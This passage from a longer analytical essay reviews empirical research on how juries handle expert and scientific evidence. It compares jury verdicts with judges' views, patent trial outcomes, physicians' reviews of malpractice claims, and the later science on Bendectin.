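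### What jurors tell interviewers

Researchers have more often had to ask jurors about their reasoning after the trial. For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony* (2003), Ivković and Hans interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials about what made an expert believable. The jurors said they considered both what kind of person the expert was and what the expert said. Ivković and Hans conclude that critics are wrong to think jurors judge experts mainly by their personal characteristics.

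This agrees with what Diamond's team heard on the tapes, which makes both findings more credible. But the interviews alone would be weak evidence of how much each factor mattered, because jurors are poor at reporting what swayed them. They also know they are supposed to decide on the evidence, so they have a reason to remember an expert's arguments and forget that they liked his manner.

Surveys have found that many jurors are wary of experts. Diamond and Salerno cite one by Shuman, Whitaker and Champagne (1994), in which 30 percent of jurors in three cities said that experts had given biased testimony. Jurors have less reason to flatter themselves on this question, and the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that they believe anyone with impressive qualifications. But it does not show whether they suspected the right experts.

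The Arizona recordings also let researchers check what they had learned from interviews. Interviews and mock trials had helped create the impression that jurors begin with firm preferences, vote immediately and then pressure the minority to give in. On the tapes, jurors often called for an early vote, but most of these calls failed because other jurors wanted to discuss the evidence or the instructions first. Diamond points out that it is difficult for a juror to report even when the first vote took place. It may be unclear whether a few nods count as a vote, or whether a vote counts if someone interrupts with a question after half the jury has spoken.

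Diamond and Salerno note that jurors' reports are more trustworthy when most members of the same jury give the same account. Researchers can use this test to establish whether a jury talked about an expert's fee, but not why each juror believed the expert, because no other juror could know that.

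## Juries compared with judges, including in patent cases

Hans would compare jurors with the judge who would otherwise decide the case alone, in a bench trial. Kalven and Zeisel made this comparison in the 1950s by asking judges presiding over jury trials to record the verdict they would have given themselves.

The civil part of the study covered about 4,000 trials. Kalven and Zeisel reported the results in *The American Jury* (1966):

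| | Jury found for plaintiff | Jury found for defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Judge would have found for plaintiff | 47% | 10% |
| Judge would have found for defendant | 12% | 31% |

Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of the trials. When they disagreed, the jury sided with the plaintiff about half the time. Vidmar (1998) points out in *The Performance of the American Civil Jury* that this contradicts the belief that juries favour plaintiffs. When plaintiffs won, juries awarded about 20 percent more on average than the judge would have.

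Judge and jury would sometimes agree by luck. Juries found for the plaintiff in 59 percent of trials, and judges would have done so in 57 percent. If each had picked winners at those rates without regard to the evidence, they would have agreed this often:

(0.59 × 0.57) + (0.41 × 0.43) ≈ 0.51

So the actual figure of 78 percent is a little more than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The table also implies an upper limit on the average accuracy of judges and juries. When they disagree, only one of them can be right. Even if both were right in all of the 78 percent of cases where they agreed, their average accuracy would be 78 percent plus half of the remaining 22, or 89 percent. The table gives no useful lower limit, because a judge and jury who believe the same mistaken expert will agree and both be wrong.

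Kalven and Zeisel told judges to say how they would decide the case before the jury returned, but Diamond and Salerno note that the judges were not asked whether they had done so. A judge who already knew the jury's verdict might have found it more reasonable. Researchers on the Arizona Jury Project did ask, and found that judges and juries agreed in 77 percent of 46 civil trials, according to Diamond's *Truth, Justice, and the Jury* (2003). This suggests that late answers did not greatly inflate Kalven and Zeisel's agreement rate. Diamond adds that when judges disagreed with a jury, they tended to describe the evidence as close.

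Judges seem to remember disagreeing with juries less often than they record doing so. In a 1987 poll that Vidmar cites, 61 percent of judges said they disagreed with civil juries no more than 10 percent of the time.

### Whether complexity makes them disagree more

If difficult evidence confused jurors but not judges, juries and judges should disagree more often in complex trials than in simple ones. Suppose they agree in 78 percent of simple trials, and that in 40 percent of complex trials the jurors are so confused that their verdict is effectively a coin toss. Agreement in complex trials would then fall to about 67 percent.

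Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed almost as often in difficult cases as in easy ones, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. When they disagreed in criminal trials, the jury was far more likely than the judge to favour acquittal. Confused jurors would presumably make mistakes in both directions, so Kalven and Zeisel concluded that juries mostly understood the evidence but required more proof than judges did before convicting.

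The argument is weaker for civil juries. *Jury Research in America* points out that when judges and juries disagreed in civil cases, neither side was consistently favored, which is the pattern random mistakes would produce. Kalven and Zeisel also planned a companion volume on civil juries but never completed it, so they left much less detail about those trials.

*Trial Complexity* (Heuer and Penrod, 1994) tested again whether judges and juries disagree more in complex trials, using a field experiment covering 75 civil and 85 criminal trials. From the judges' ratings, Heuer and Penrod identified three kinds of complexity: difficult evidence, a large amount of evidence, and difficult law. They found no reliable link between complexity and disagreement. But only 67 civil trials had usable verdicts, so agreement would have had to be about 23 percentage points lower in the more complex half than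 in the other half for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

Judges and juries agreed in only 63 percent of those 67 trials, well below Kalven and Zeisel's figure. This may be because the researchers had, according to Vidmar, asked judges to include some complex trials. If so, the low overall rate is some evidence that complexity does affect agreement.

Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, had a larger sample, of about 300 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They asked both judges and jurors to rate how complex the evidence was on a seven-point scale, and then checked how often the two agreed on the verdict:

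| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, using judges' ratings | Agreement, using jurors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 of 172 (76%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Medium | 84 of 104 (81%) | 161 of 214 (75%) |
| High | 7 of 13 (54%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Judges and juries agreed about as often in trials of medium complexity as in trials of low complexity. Agreement fell to 54 percent in the trials that judges found most complex, which is worrying, but there were only 13 of these, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 77 percent. There was no similar fall in the trials that jurors found most complex. Location mattered more than complexity. Judges and juries agreed in almost nine out of ten trials in Los Angeles and Phoenix, but in only about two out of three in the Bronx and Washington.

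So the evidence that judges and juries agree about as often when cases get harder comes mostly from trials of ordinary difficulty. A case like Hardeman's would belong in the bottom row of the table, which has almost no evidence.

Even good evidence that judges and juries agree as often in complex trials as in simple ones would show only that jurors were no more confused than judges. If both were confused and guessed at random, they would agree only half the time, so the agreement rate would fall in complex trials. Agreement could stay high despite their confusion only if it led them to the same verdict, for example because both trusted the expert from the more famous university or missed the same confound. Whether agreement is evidence of accuracy therefore depends on whether judges and jurors tend to make the same mistakes.

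### How well judges understand science

Judges seem to make many of the same mistakes as jurors. In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science* (2000), Kovera and McAuliff gave Florida judges a harassment case like the one they later used with jurors. The expert's study was either sound or had one of the same three flaws. The judges were about as willing to admit the flawed versions as the sound one. Whether a journal had reviewed and published the study also made no difference. Judges with some scientific training were better at recognising flaws.

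In *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* criteria. Most of the judges understood peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of what makes a theory testable or what an error rate is. Jurors, similarly, could often use outward signs of scientific quality but had more trouble with the methods themselves.

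Hans cites the legal scholar Christa Laser's finding that only 7.35 percent of federal judges majored in science or technology at college. A jury has more members, so even if each juror were no more likely than a judge to have such a background, a jury of eight would include at least one person who did 46 percent of the time. The Federal Judicial Center argues more generally that groups have an advantage in complex trials because they are more likely to include someone very able, their members remember more between them, and they can correct each other's errors.

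Judges also share some of jurors' biases. Diamond and Salerno describe an experiment by Landsman and Rakos (1994) in which judges and jurors read about a product liability case. Both groups were more likely to find the defendant liable if they had learned of prejudicial evidence that the court had ruled inadmissible. In another study, which Hans cites, state judges and law students rated research on the death penalty more highly when its results matched their own views.

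These findings suggest that judges and juries could realistically make the same mistakes, so 78 percent agreement between them is only weak evidence that civil verdicts are accurate. It is better evidence that replacing juries with judges would change fewer verdicts than critics of the jury expect. Judges have some advantages that these experiments leave out. They can reread the expert reports, take weeks to decide, and learn from earlier trials, and in federal court they must state their findings and legal conclusions.

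*How Judges View Civil Juries* describes a 1987 survey in which judges had less confidence in juries when cases were complex. A majority still rejected limits on juries in highly technical or scientific cases.

### What a patent jury decides

Patent trials are a hard test of this preference, because the evidence may concern software, chemistry or gene sequences. Alfred Covello, a federal judge who couldn't see how anyone could try such a case to a jury, said of the experience, "It's like somebody hit you between your eyes with a four-by-four." Evidently he found the cases hard too. In the late 1990s, about 100 patent cases a year reached trial and more than 600 federal trial judges were active, so the average judge would have seen one about every six years.

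A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. It ends with numbered sentences, called claims, that define what the patent covers. In a patent trial, jurors may have to decide whether the defendant's product falls within the claims (infringement), whether the invention was new and inventive enough to deserve a patent (validity), and how much the patent holder should receive in damages. The patent holder has to prove infringement by a preponderance of the evidence, but the defendant has to meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence to prove invalidity, because the law presumes the Patent Office was right to grant the patent.

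Jurors also used to help decide what a patent's claims meant. Herbert Markman, who had patented a system for tracking inventory in dry-cleaning shops, sued Westview Instruments for infringement. The jury sided with him, but the trial judge overrode the verdict, holding that "inventory" had to include the clothes themselves, which Westview's system did not track. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the Supreme Court held that only judges may interpret a patent's claims, partly because they are trained to read legal documents.

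The judge's interpretation of a patent's claims often decides the case, since a product may infringe on one reading and not on another. According to *District Judges and Patent Cases*, when a trial judge had misread the claims, the appeals court had to reverse or set aside the judgment in 81 percent of cases.

### Seventeen years of patent trials

The legal scholar Kimberly Moore (2000), in *Judges, Juries, and Patent Cases*, followed every American patent case that went to trial from 1983 to 1999. Juries decided 533 of them and judges decided 676. Patent holders did better before juries overall and on every issue:

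| Finding in favour of the patent holder | Juries | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Won the case | 68% | 51% |
| Patent valid | 71% | 64% |
| Patent enforceable | 75% | 72% |
| Patent infringed | 71% | 59% |
| Infringement deliberate | 71% | 53% |

(A court may refuse to enforce a valid patent if, for example, the inventor deceived the Patent Office.)

All these differences except the one on enforceability were larger than chance would readily explain. They fit the complaint that jurors sympathise with inventors. Moore points out that they also fit jurors failing to understand the technology, since jurors who miss subtle differences between two devices will find infringement too often. But the gaps were smaller than many patent lawyers would have guessed. In a survey Moore ran in 1999, 47 heads of corporate patent departments rated their confidence that juries could understand the technology at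 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.6 for judges.

Moore suspected that jurors paid little attention to the standard of proof. A patent holder must prove infringement by a preponderance of the evidence, and must prove that it was deliberate by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, yet juries decided each question in the patent holder's favor 71 percent of the time. The comparison is loose because the question of deliberate infringement usually matters only after the patent holder has proved infringement.

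She was also concerned that juries seemed to choose a winner instead of deciding each issue separately. When a trial involved both validity and infringement, juries decided both for the same side 86 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for judges. About half of this gap arises because juries favoured patent holders more often on each issue, as the table shows. Even if the two issues were decided independently at those rates, both decisions would favour the same side 59 percent of the time for juries and 53 percent for judges. The other half of the gap may mean that jurors let their view of one issue influence their view of the other.

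The most troubling pattern was that juries tended to favor whichever side had sued. Usually the patent holder sues, but a company that expects an accusation can sue first and ask the court to declare that it has done nothing wrong. Before juries, patent holders won 68 percent of the time when they had sued and only 38 percent when the other side had. Before judges, patent holders did no worse when the other side had sued, which suggests that the gap did not arise because companies sue first only when they have a strong case. Moore suggests that jurors saw the party who sued as the victim. If she is right, jurors were relying on a cue that had nothing to do with the technology.

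The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld 78 percent of the jury findings it reviewed and the same share of judges' findings. Moore warns that this does not show juries and judges were equally accurate. An appeals court gives the benefit of the doubt to whoever heard the witnesses. A trial judge has to give reasons, which the appeals court can examine for mistakes. A jury usually gives none, so the appeals court assumes the jury found every disputed fact in the winner's favour. A verdict could therefore easily be upheld even if the jury badly misunderstood the technology.

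### Which disputes reach trial, and who decides them

Only 6.9 percent of the patent suits in Moore's period went to trial, and they were not a random sample. The economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in 1984 how settlement can distort win rates. Suppose a patent holder is suing for $10 million and a trial would cost each side $1 million. If the patent holder expects to win with probability p, he should accept any settlement above 10p − 1 million. If the defendant thinks the patent holder will win with probability d, it should pay anything up to 10d + 1 million. They will go to trial only if

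10p − 1 > 10d + 1, or p − d > 0.2

For a case to reach trial, the patent holder has to rate his chances of winning at least 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does. Two competent lawyers are unlikely to disagree that much about a one-sided case, so most cases that reach trial will be close, and each side should win about half of them.

The same reasoning makes a bias that litigants know about hard to detect from win rates. If everyone expects juries to favour patent holders, defendants will pay more to settle. The disputes that still reach trial will be those in which the jury's bias roughly offsets the patent holder's weak evidence, and patent holders will again win about half. So a win rate near 50 percent, like the one in trials before judges, doesn't prove that the judges were neutral.

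The theory explains patent holders' 68 percent win rate before juries less well. Patent holders often have more at stake than defendants, because a finding that a patent is invalid in one case effectively ends it against everyone. They may therefore settle doubtful cases and try only strong ones, but this should have raised their win rate before judges too. Moore suggests that lawyers had not yet learned to predict juries, which heard under 3 percent of patent trials in the late 1960s and 59 percent in the late 1990s. She expected the win rate to move towards 50 percent as lawyers gained experience.

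Later figures partly support Moore's findings. RPX's *How Fair Are Jury Verdicts?* (2018) reports that patent holders won about six in ten jury verdicts from 2013 to 2018. In the Eastern District of Texas, a popular place to file patent suits, they won half, according to Managing IP's *Plaintiffs favoured in 60% of US patent case jury verdicts since 2013*. RPX, which helps companies defend themselves against patent suits, may not have counted wins as Moore did, so the apparent fall from 68 percent is only suggestive. *Understanding the Realities of Modern Patent Litigation* (Allison, Lemley and Schwartz, 2014) found that the basic outcomes of patent suits had stayed much the same for twenty years, even though very different kinds of companies were now bringing them.

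Selection also makes it hard to tell whether jurors favor the underdog. *Populism and Patents* (Moore 2007) reports that individuals won 74 percent of patent jury trials against corporations. Jurors may have been biased against corporations, but an individual who finds a lawyer willing to take on a large company, and then turns down its settlement offers, probably has a better case than most.

A patent case goes to a jury if either side asks for one, so judges decide only the cases in which neither side did. A patent holder with an appealing story, such as years of work in a garage, has good reason to ask. Moore tried to adjust for differences between the cases and estimated that a patent holder with a 50 percent chance of winning before a judge would have a 65 percent chance before a jury. But she could adjust only for the year and for who had sued, not for the strength of the evidence.

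In other civil cases, plaintiffs do better before judges. They won 65.7 percent of bench trials and 53.2 percent of jury trials in 2005, according to US Justice Department figures in *Snapshot of Justice* (2010), a report by the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue. Juries may favour patent holders and disfavour other plaintiffs, but lawyers may also send different kinds of cases to juries than to judges. We cannot tell from win rates alone which explanation is right.

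Kalven and Zeisel's method avoids this last problem, because judge and jury decide the same case. To find out whether juries favour patent holders, researchers could ask the judges in patent jury trials to record their own verdicts. Settlements would still affect the results, because if the cases that reach trial are unusually close, judges and juries probably agree less often about them than they would about lawsuits in general.

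## Malpractice verdicts compared with physicians' reviews

Judges and juries may agree because they make the same mistakes, so researchers have also compared the outcomes of medical malpractice claims with the opinions of physicians who read the file and rated the care.

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to prove that a doctor was negligent, meaning that the care fell below the standard of competent practice, and that this caused an injury. Both sides call doctors as experts. Many physicians believe the verdicts are unfair, and the law professor Philip Peters tested that belief in *Doctors & Juries* (2007).

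### A New Jersey insurer's files

Mark Taragin and colleagues (1992) studied 8,231 closed cases from an insurance company owned by New Jersey doctors. When a claim arrived, the company asked the accused doctor about it. If the doctor admitted a mistake, the company classed the case as indefensible. A volunteer physician from the same specialty reviewed the remaining cases, except those in which the care was clearly sound. The company rated 62 percent of cases defensible, 25 percent indefensible and 13 percent unclear.

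Patients received money in 21 percent of the defensible cases, 59 percent of the unclear ones and 91 percent of the indefensible ones. The company used the ratings to decide which cases to settle, so payments were bound to follow them. Verdicts are a better test of accuracy because the company did not control them.

Patients won 24 percent of the verdicts. *Surprise! Juries Favor Doctors*, a post on the law blog Day on Torts, quotes figures showing that they won 21 percent of the defensible cases, 30 percent of the unclear ones and 42 percent of the indefensible ones. Juries were twice as likely to side with the patient when the company's reviewers thought the care was indefensible as when they thought it was defensible, but doctors still won most of the indefensible cases.

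That last result may be less damning than it looks, because the company had already settled most of the indefensible cases. In those it took to trial, later evidence may have cast doubt on the early rating, or the doctor may have refused to settle, as the policy allowed.

Taragin's team also checked whether jurors favoured badly injured patients out of sympathy. Patients won 23 percent of verdicts when the injury was minor, 25 percent when it was moderate and 23 percent when it was grave or fatal. This is some evidence that sympathy did not sway the verdicts, but it isn't conclusive. Lawyers may take weaker cases to trial when the injury is severe, because the possible award is larger, and this could have hidden any effect of sympathy.

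### What 73 percent agreement measures

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) covered a larger and more varied set of insurers. Physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five insurers in four regions of the United States, spending an average of 1.6 hours on each file. They used a scale from 1 (little or no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain) to rate their confidence that a medical error had caused the injury. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as an error.

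The outcome matched the reviewers' opinion in 73 percent of claims. In 16 percent, the reviewers found an error but the patient received nothing, and in about 10 percent, the patient received money although the reviewers found no error or no injury. The share of claims paid rose steadily with the reviewers' confidence that an error had occurred, from 19 percent at the bottom of the scale to 84 percent at the top.

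But these are mostly findings about insurers and lawyers. Only 215 of the claims, or 15 percent, ended in a trial verdict. The study gives the reviewers' opinion for 208 of them:

| | Patient won | Patient lost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers found an error | 39 | 52 |
| Reviewers found no error | 11 | 106 |

(These counts give 50 wins for patients, while another table in the same study gives 45. Studdert and colleagues also did not separate jury verdicts from judges' verdicts, though juries decide most American malpractice trials.)

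The verdict matched the reviewers' opinion in 145 of the 208 trials, or 70 percent. That is only 14 points more than if juries had found for the doctor every time. But the verdicts did depend on the quality of the care. Patients won 43 percent of the trials in which reviewers found an error and only 9 percent of the others, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance.

Verdicts and settlements matched the reviewers' opinions about equally often, but the mismatches went against the patient in 83 percent of cases among verdicts, compared with 58 percent among claims resolved out of court. Trials were much better at protecting doctors from bad claims than at compensating patients with good ones.

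Peters found the same pattern when he combined earlier research. He used seven studies that compared verdicts with reviewers' opinions, according to Live Science's *Juries Overwhelmingly Side With Doctors in Malpractice Cases*. ABA Journal's *Opening Statements* gives his estimates of how often patients won, which the table sets beside the two studies above:

| Evidence against the doctor, as reviewers rated it | New Jersey verdicts | Peters's synthesis | Studdert and colleagues, verdicts only |
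|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21% | 10–20% | 9% |
| Unclear | 30% | 20–30% | not separated |
| Strong | 42% | 50% | 43% |

Both columns show that juries reject most claims that physicians consider weak and about half of those that physicians consider strong. The columns overlap, because Peters included the New Jersey data.

### Why a low win rate proves little

Patients usually lose malpractice trials. Vidmar cites figures showing that they won 30 percent of malpractice jury trials in a sample of large American counties in 1992, while plaintiffs in car accident trials won 60 percent. *Medical Malpractice Lawsuits Involving Percutaneous Coronary and Peripheral Intervention* covers suits over procedures in which doctors treat narrowed arteries through a thin tube. Juries in those suits found for 13 patients and 43 doctors, so patients won 23 percent of the verdicts. That sample is small and may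 not be representative, because it comes from a commercial legal database.

Vidmar points out that win rates alone are equally compatible with the view that every plaintiff should have won and the view that none should have. These figures could therefore be taken as evidence either that juries protect doctors or that most malpractice suits are baseless. Some of the hospitals and doctors in a case may also settle before trial, leaving the jury to decide only about those who remain.

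The physicians' ratings help explain why patients lost most of the trials. In the study by Studdert and colleagues, 23 percent of the claims without an error went to a verdict, compared with 10 percent of the claims with one. Insurers had paid to settle most of the claims with an error, so claims without one made up more than half of the trials. If every verdict had matched the reviewers' opinion, patients would still have lost most trials, but they would have won 44 percent of them instead of 24 percent.

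Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) examined 6,779 closed claims, of which 65.9 percent were dropped or dismissed and another 22.8 percent were settled. Those that do reach a jury are mostly claims that the insurer refused to pay and the patient kept pursuing.

Patients' win rates can be low even without juries. In Japan, where judges decide civil cases, courts accepted the patient's claim in 24.2 percent of 4,734 judgments from 2006 to 2021, according to *Characteristics and trends of medical malpractice claims in Japan*. Japanese law and settlement practices differ from American ones, so this does not show that Japanese judges and American juries are equally strict.

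### How far to trust the reviewers

Physicians often disagree about whether a colleague made a mistake. Studdert and colleagues had a second physician review about a tenth of the files without seeing the first review. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.63 for whether an error had occurred, which means the two physicians agreed about 83 percent of the time if the rechecked files had the same share of errors as the rest. Kappa was only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses, or about 73 percent agreement.

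A jury can hardly match the reviewers more often than they match each other. A simple model gives an idea of how much their disagreements matter. Suppose each reviewer is right with probability a, and that one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to another's. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.83, so a ≈ 0.91

If verdicts are right with probability v, and their mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', then verdicts and reviewers match with probability:

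av + (1 − a)(1 − v) = 0.70, so v ≈ 0.75

On these assumptions, about three in four verdicts were right, slightly more than the 70 percent that matched the physicians' reviews. The true figure could be higher if the cases that went to trial were harder for reviewers to judge than the average claim. It could be lower if juries and reviewers made the same mistakes, for example because both gave a respected surgeon too much benefit of the doubt.

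The reviewers also knew how each lawsuit had ended, because Studdert and colleagues could not remove that information from the files. They told the reviewers to ignore it, but people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias). A reviewer who saw that a jury had awarded damages might have looked harder for an error, which would make the verdicts seem more accurate than they were. The New Jersey company rated its cases before trial, so its ratings do not have this problem.

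Knowing how badly the patient was hurt can bias reviewers too. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested this in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, using summaries of 21 real cases of complications from anaesthesia. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only the severity of the injury. The severity influenced anaesthetists' judgments of whether the care had been appropriate, even though the care was the same in both versions.

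The effect may have been small in the study by Studdert and colleagues, whose reviewers found errors in 57 percent of claims over minor physical injuries and 64 percent of claims over deaths. The gap could also arise without bias, since serious mistakes may cause serious injuries.

A radiology experiment described in Spokane Journal's *Study questions use of paid experts in malpractice cases* suggests that reviewers can reach very different conclusions when they know neither the outcome nor that anyone has sued. Thirty-one radiologists read a set of scans, including one from a malpractice suit in which paid experts had said the original radiologist missed three spinal injuries. All 31 missed two of those injuries. In a similar case that had not led to a lawsuit, 30 of the 31 identified the injuries correctly.

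Missing an injury is hardly negligent if 31 radiologists looking at the scan in the ordinary way cannot see it, though the paid experts may have been right that the injuries were there. The case settled, so no jury decided it. A jury that sided with the paid experts would probably have been wrong, and a physician who reviewed the file already knowing where the injuries were might have made the same mistake.

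Reviewers may also go easy on fellow doctors. In New Jersey, the physician who reviewed a case discussed it with the accused doctor, the defence lawyer and the insurer's representative, but not with anyone from the patient's side. Taragin's team acknowledged that this process might favour the doctor. If it did, some of the patients who won "defensible" cases deserved to win. But leniency would also make the indefensible cases more troubling, because even a sympathetic colleague would not defend the care.

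### Why doctors win cases that reviewers think they should lose

Jurors and reviewers may have disagreed partly because they answered different questions. The reviewers in the study by Studdert and colleagues looked for error, which they defined as failing to carry out a plan as intended or using a wrong plan. An error is not always negligence, since a competent surgeon's hand can slip. But Studdert's team thinks the two concepts are so close that even experts struggle to explain the difference, so the distinction probably accounts for only some of the 52 mismatches. The burden of proof may account for others, since the defendant wins if jurors find the experts on both sides equally convincing.

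Peters concludes that defendants and their hired experts are better than plaintiffs and theirs at persuading juries to decide against the reviewers' opinion. He argues that a battle of experts is "more likely to shelter negligent physicians", whereas critics of the jury had assumed it would let patients win money they did not deserve (quoted in KevinMD's *An against-the-grain study suggesting that health courts actually would be tougher*, 2007).

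Live Science reports two possible reasons. Peters suggests that the defence has better experts, while Vidmar suggests that jurors respect doctors. An insurer that defends many claims can learn which witnesses jurors find convincing and can afford to hire them. If better experts are the reason, jurors are responding to the quality of the presentation as well as the quality of the care. If respect is the reason, jurors would be closer to deferring to doctors, although they also have to discount the doctor who testifies for the patient.

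In Levett and Kovera's mock trials, opposing experts made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony whether or not it was sound. This scepticism may also help doctors win. It cannot be the whole explanation, because jurors who doubted every patient's expert equally would not have found for patients so much more often when reviewers thought the care was bad.

To choose between these explanations, researchers would need physicians to rate the trial testimony as well as the care. If the patient's expert explains a good claim badly, the jury may correctly judge the evidence it hears and still reach the wrong verdict.

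Some reformers would move malpractice claims to specialised health courts, partly because jurors lack medical knowledge. Peters thinks doctors might do worse there. KevinMD cites his point that patients have consistently done better before judges than before juries, although judges and juries hear different cases. A specialist judge might recognise bad care despite a polished defence. Juries find for doctors in about half of the cases that other doctors think the defendant should lose, and doctors would give up that advantage by moving to health courts.

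## Toxic tort trials compared with the later science

Toxic tort verdicts can sometimes be checked more reliably than malpractice verdicts, where the reviewing physician is one more expert with an opinion. Scientists go on studying a chemical long after the trial and may eventually agree on whether it causes the disease, though they can rarely say whether it made a particular person ill.

### From a population to one plaintiff

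The formula (RR − 1)/RR, which came up in Hardeman's case, is the usual way to get from a study of thousands of people to one plaintiff. RR is the relative risk, or how many times likelier exposed people are to get the disease. Suppose 100 people in a large group would get a certain cancer over their lifetimes anyway, and a factory then exposes the whole group to a chemical:

| Relative risk | Cases with exposure | Extra cases | Chance that exposure caused a given case |
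|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 140 | 40 | 29% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 200 | 67% |

If the relative risk were the only evidence, a plaintiff would win at 3 but narrowly lose at 2, so some courts have treated 2 as a threshold.

The main objection to this threshold is that the formula counts only the extra cases. A chemical can also harm people by giving them a cancer at 50 that they would otherwise have developed at 60. Suppose the chemical in the first row did this to half of the 100 people who would have become ill anyway. The total is still 140 and the relative risk is still 1.4, but the chemical has now harmed 90 of the 140, or 64 percent. Researchers cannot tell from a lifetime count of cases how many came early. So the formula gives the minimum share of cases in which the chemical did harm (assuming that it never prevents the disease), and a claim can be more likely true than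 not even when the relative risk is below 2.

On the other hand, bias or confounding can more easily account for a low relative risk. Smoking, or sick people's better recall of their exposures, could produce a relative risk of 1.4 even if the chemical has no effect and the true figure is 1. Producing a 3 would take a much larger bias. A threshold of 2 therefore blocks some good claims, but it also blocks some that rest on weak studies.

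Jurors may not accept this kind of arithmetic even when it favours the plaintiff. Vidmar describes experiments in which the psychologist Gary Wells gave 740 students and 111 experienced trial judges short cases that rested entirely on probabilities. Neither group gave the numbers much weight, even when they were strong enough to decide the case. A plaintiff whose only evidence was a relative risk of 3 might well lose before either group. In practice, plaintiffs bring experts who also discuss the individual patient, and often win. In large American counties in 1992, plaintiffs won 73 percent of jury trials over toxic substances, the highest share of any kind of case Vidmar lists.

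### What the science showed about Bendectin

The clearest examples of juries getting the science wrong come from lawsuits over Bendectin, the morning-sickness drug at issue in *Daubert*. From the mid-1970s, families sued its maker, Merrell Dow, claiming the drug had caused birth defects, including missing or shortened limbs. Law professor Joseph Sanders studied the litigation for years, reading trial transcripts and interviewing jurors.

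Some of the evidence was unusually simple. According to Schachtman Law's *The First Daubert Motion* (2026), a post on a pro-defence blog, there were several years when roughly half of all pregnant women took Bendectin. When Merrell withdrew the drug because of the cost of the lawsuits, the rate of birth defects did not change.

If the drug had doubled the risk of birth defects, the overall rate while half of pregnant women took it would have been

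(0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.5

times the normal rate, and it would have fallen by a third after the withdrawal. Even a relative risk of 1.4 would have meant a fall of a sixth. Comparisons of this kind are usually poor evidence, because so many other things change from year to year, but few drugs have had so many users and then disappeared so abruptly.

If Bendectin had doubled the rate of only one rare defect, this comparison could have missed it, because the total would hardly have changed. Checking for such an effect required studies of particular defects, and those did not establish a link either. Sanders wrote in 1993 that the weight of scientific opinion was against the plaintiffs. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration again approved the same combination of ingredients for morning sickness.

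### Why the Havner jury got it wrong

Juries reached different verdicts on Bendectin. In 1985 a single jury in an Ohio federal court heard many families' claims together, covering 557 cases from the court's own district and 261 that had opted in (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, *In Re Richardson-Merrell, Inc*, 1985). The jury found for Merrell, which had earlier offered $120 million to settle all present and future Bendectin claims. Other juries, hearing one family's case at a time, found for the plaintiffs.

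The juries' record is poor when measured by verdicts. A family could win only by proving that the drug caused the defect, so every verdict for a family was a mistake, judged by the later science. Juries decided nearly all the claims correctly, but only because one jury rejected 818 of them in a single verdict. If that jury had found for the families, juries would have been wrong on nearly all the claims.

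Sanders interviewed the jurors who made one of these mistakes, in the Texas case *Havner v. Merrell Dow*. According to Vidmar's summary, the jurors varied widely in how well they could describe the scientific evidence, and those with more education or more demanding jobs did better. Sanders judged that the jurors had not fully understood the case in their deliberations. He thought they had worked hard but had spent much of their time on animal studies, when the studies of human pregnancies were far more informative.

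He put much of the blame on Merrell's lawyers, who presented their case badly, and on the judge, whose instructions pointed the jurors towards the animal studies. He also blamed a common court rule that lets an expert quote from a published study but doesn't let jurors take it into the jury room. As a result, the Havner jurors could not read and compare the human studies while they deliberated.

Sanders also read the transcripts of six Bendectin trials and concluded that trial procedure makes it hard for jurors to see where the weight of scientific opinion lies. For example, one witness describes a long series of studies that found no effect, then another with similar credentials and about as much time on the stand explains why he interprets them differently. To a juror, this looks like one scientist disagreeing with another. Cheng's proposal to ask jurors what the scientific community believes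 is meant to address this problem, and it would probably have led to the right verdict in *Havner*.

### What judges did about it

Judges responded by taking the question away from juries. Sanders (1994), *Scientific Validity, Admissibility, and Mass Torts after Daubert*, describes two decisions from the same appeals court in Washington, DC, that show how much their approach changed. In 1984 the court upheld a verdict for a man who blamed the herbicide paraquat for his lung disease, although his doctors relied on little more than their own observations and some similar cases. The court held that if experts would testify to a link, it was up to the jury whether to believe them. Four years later it rejected a Bendectin claim, reasoning that the question was scientific and the law had to turn to scientists to answer it.

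The court said it treated the cases differently because scientists had studied Bendectin much more thoroughly than paraquat. The distinction is sensible, though Sanders doubts it shows that the Bendectin experts had less evidence for their opinions than the paraquat doctors did.

In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court also overturned the Havner verdict, holding that the family's evidence was too weak to support a finding of causation. The court treated a doubled risk as a useful guide for judging population studies, but not as a rigid test. That December, a Pennsylvania court overrode a jury's verdict in another Bendectin case, which effectively ended the litigation, according to FindLaw's *Products Liability Update*. According to the publisher's description of Sanders's book *Bendectin on Trial*, in twenty years nobody had collected any damages.

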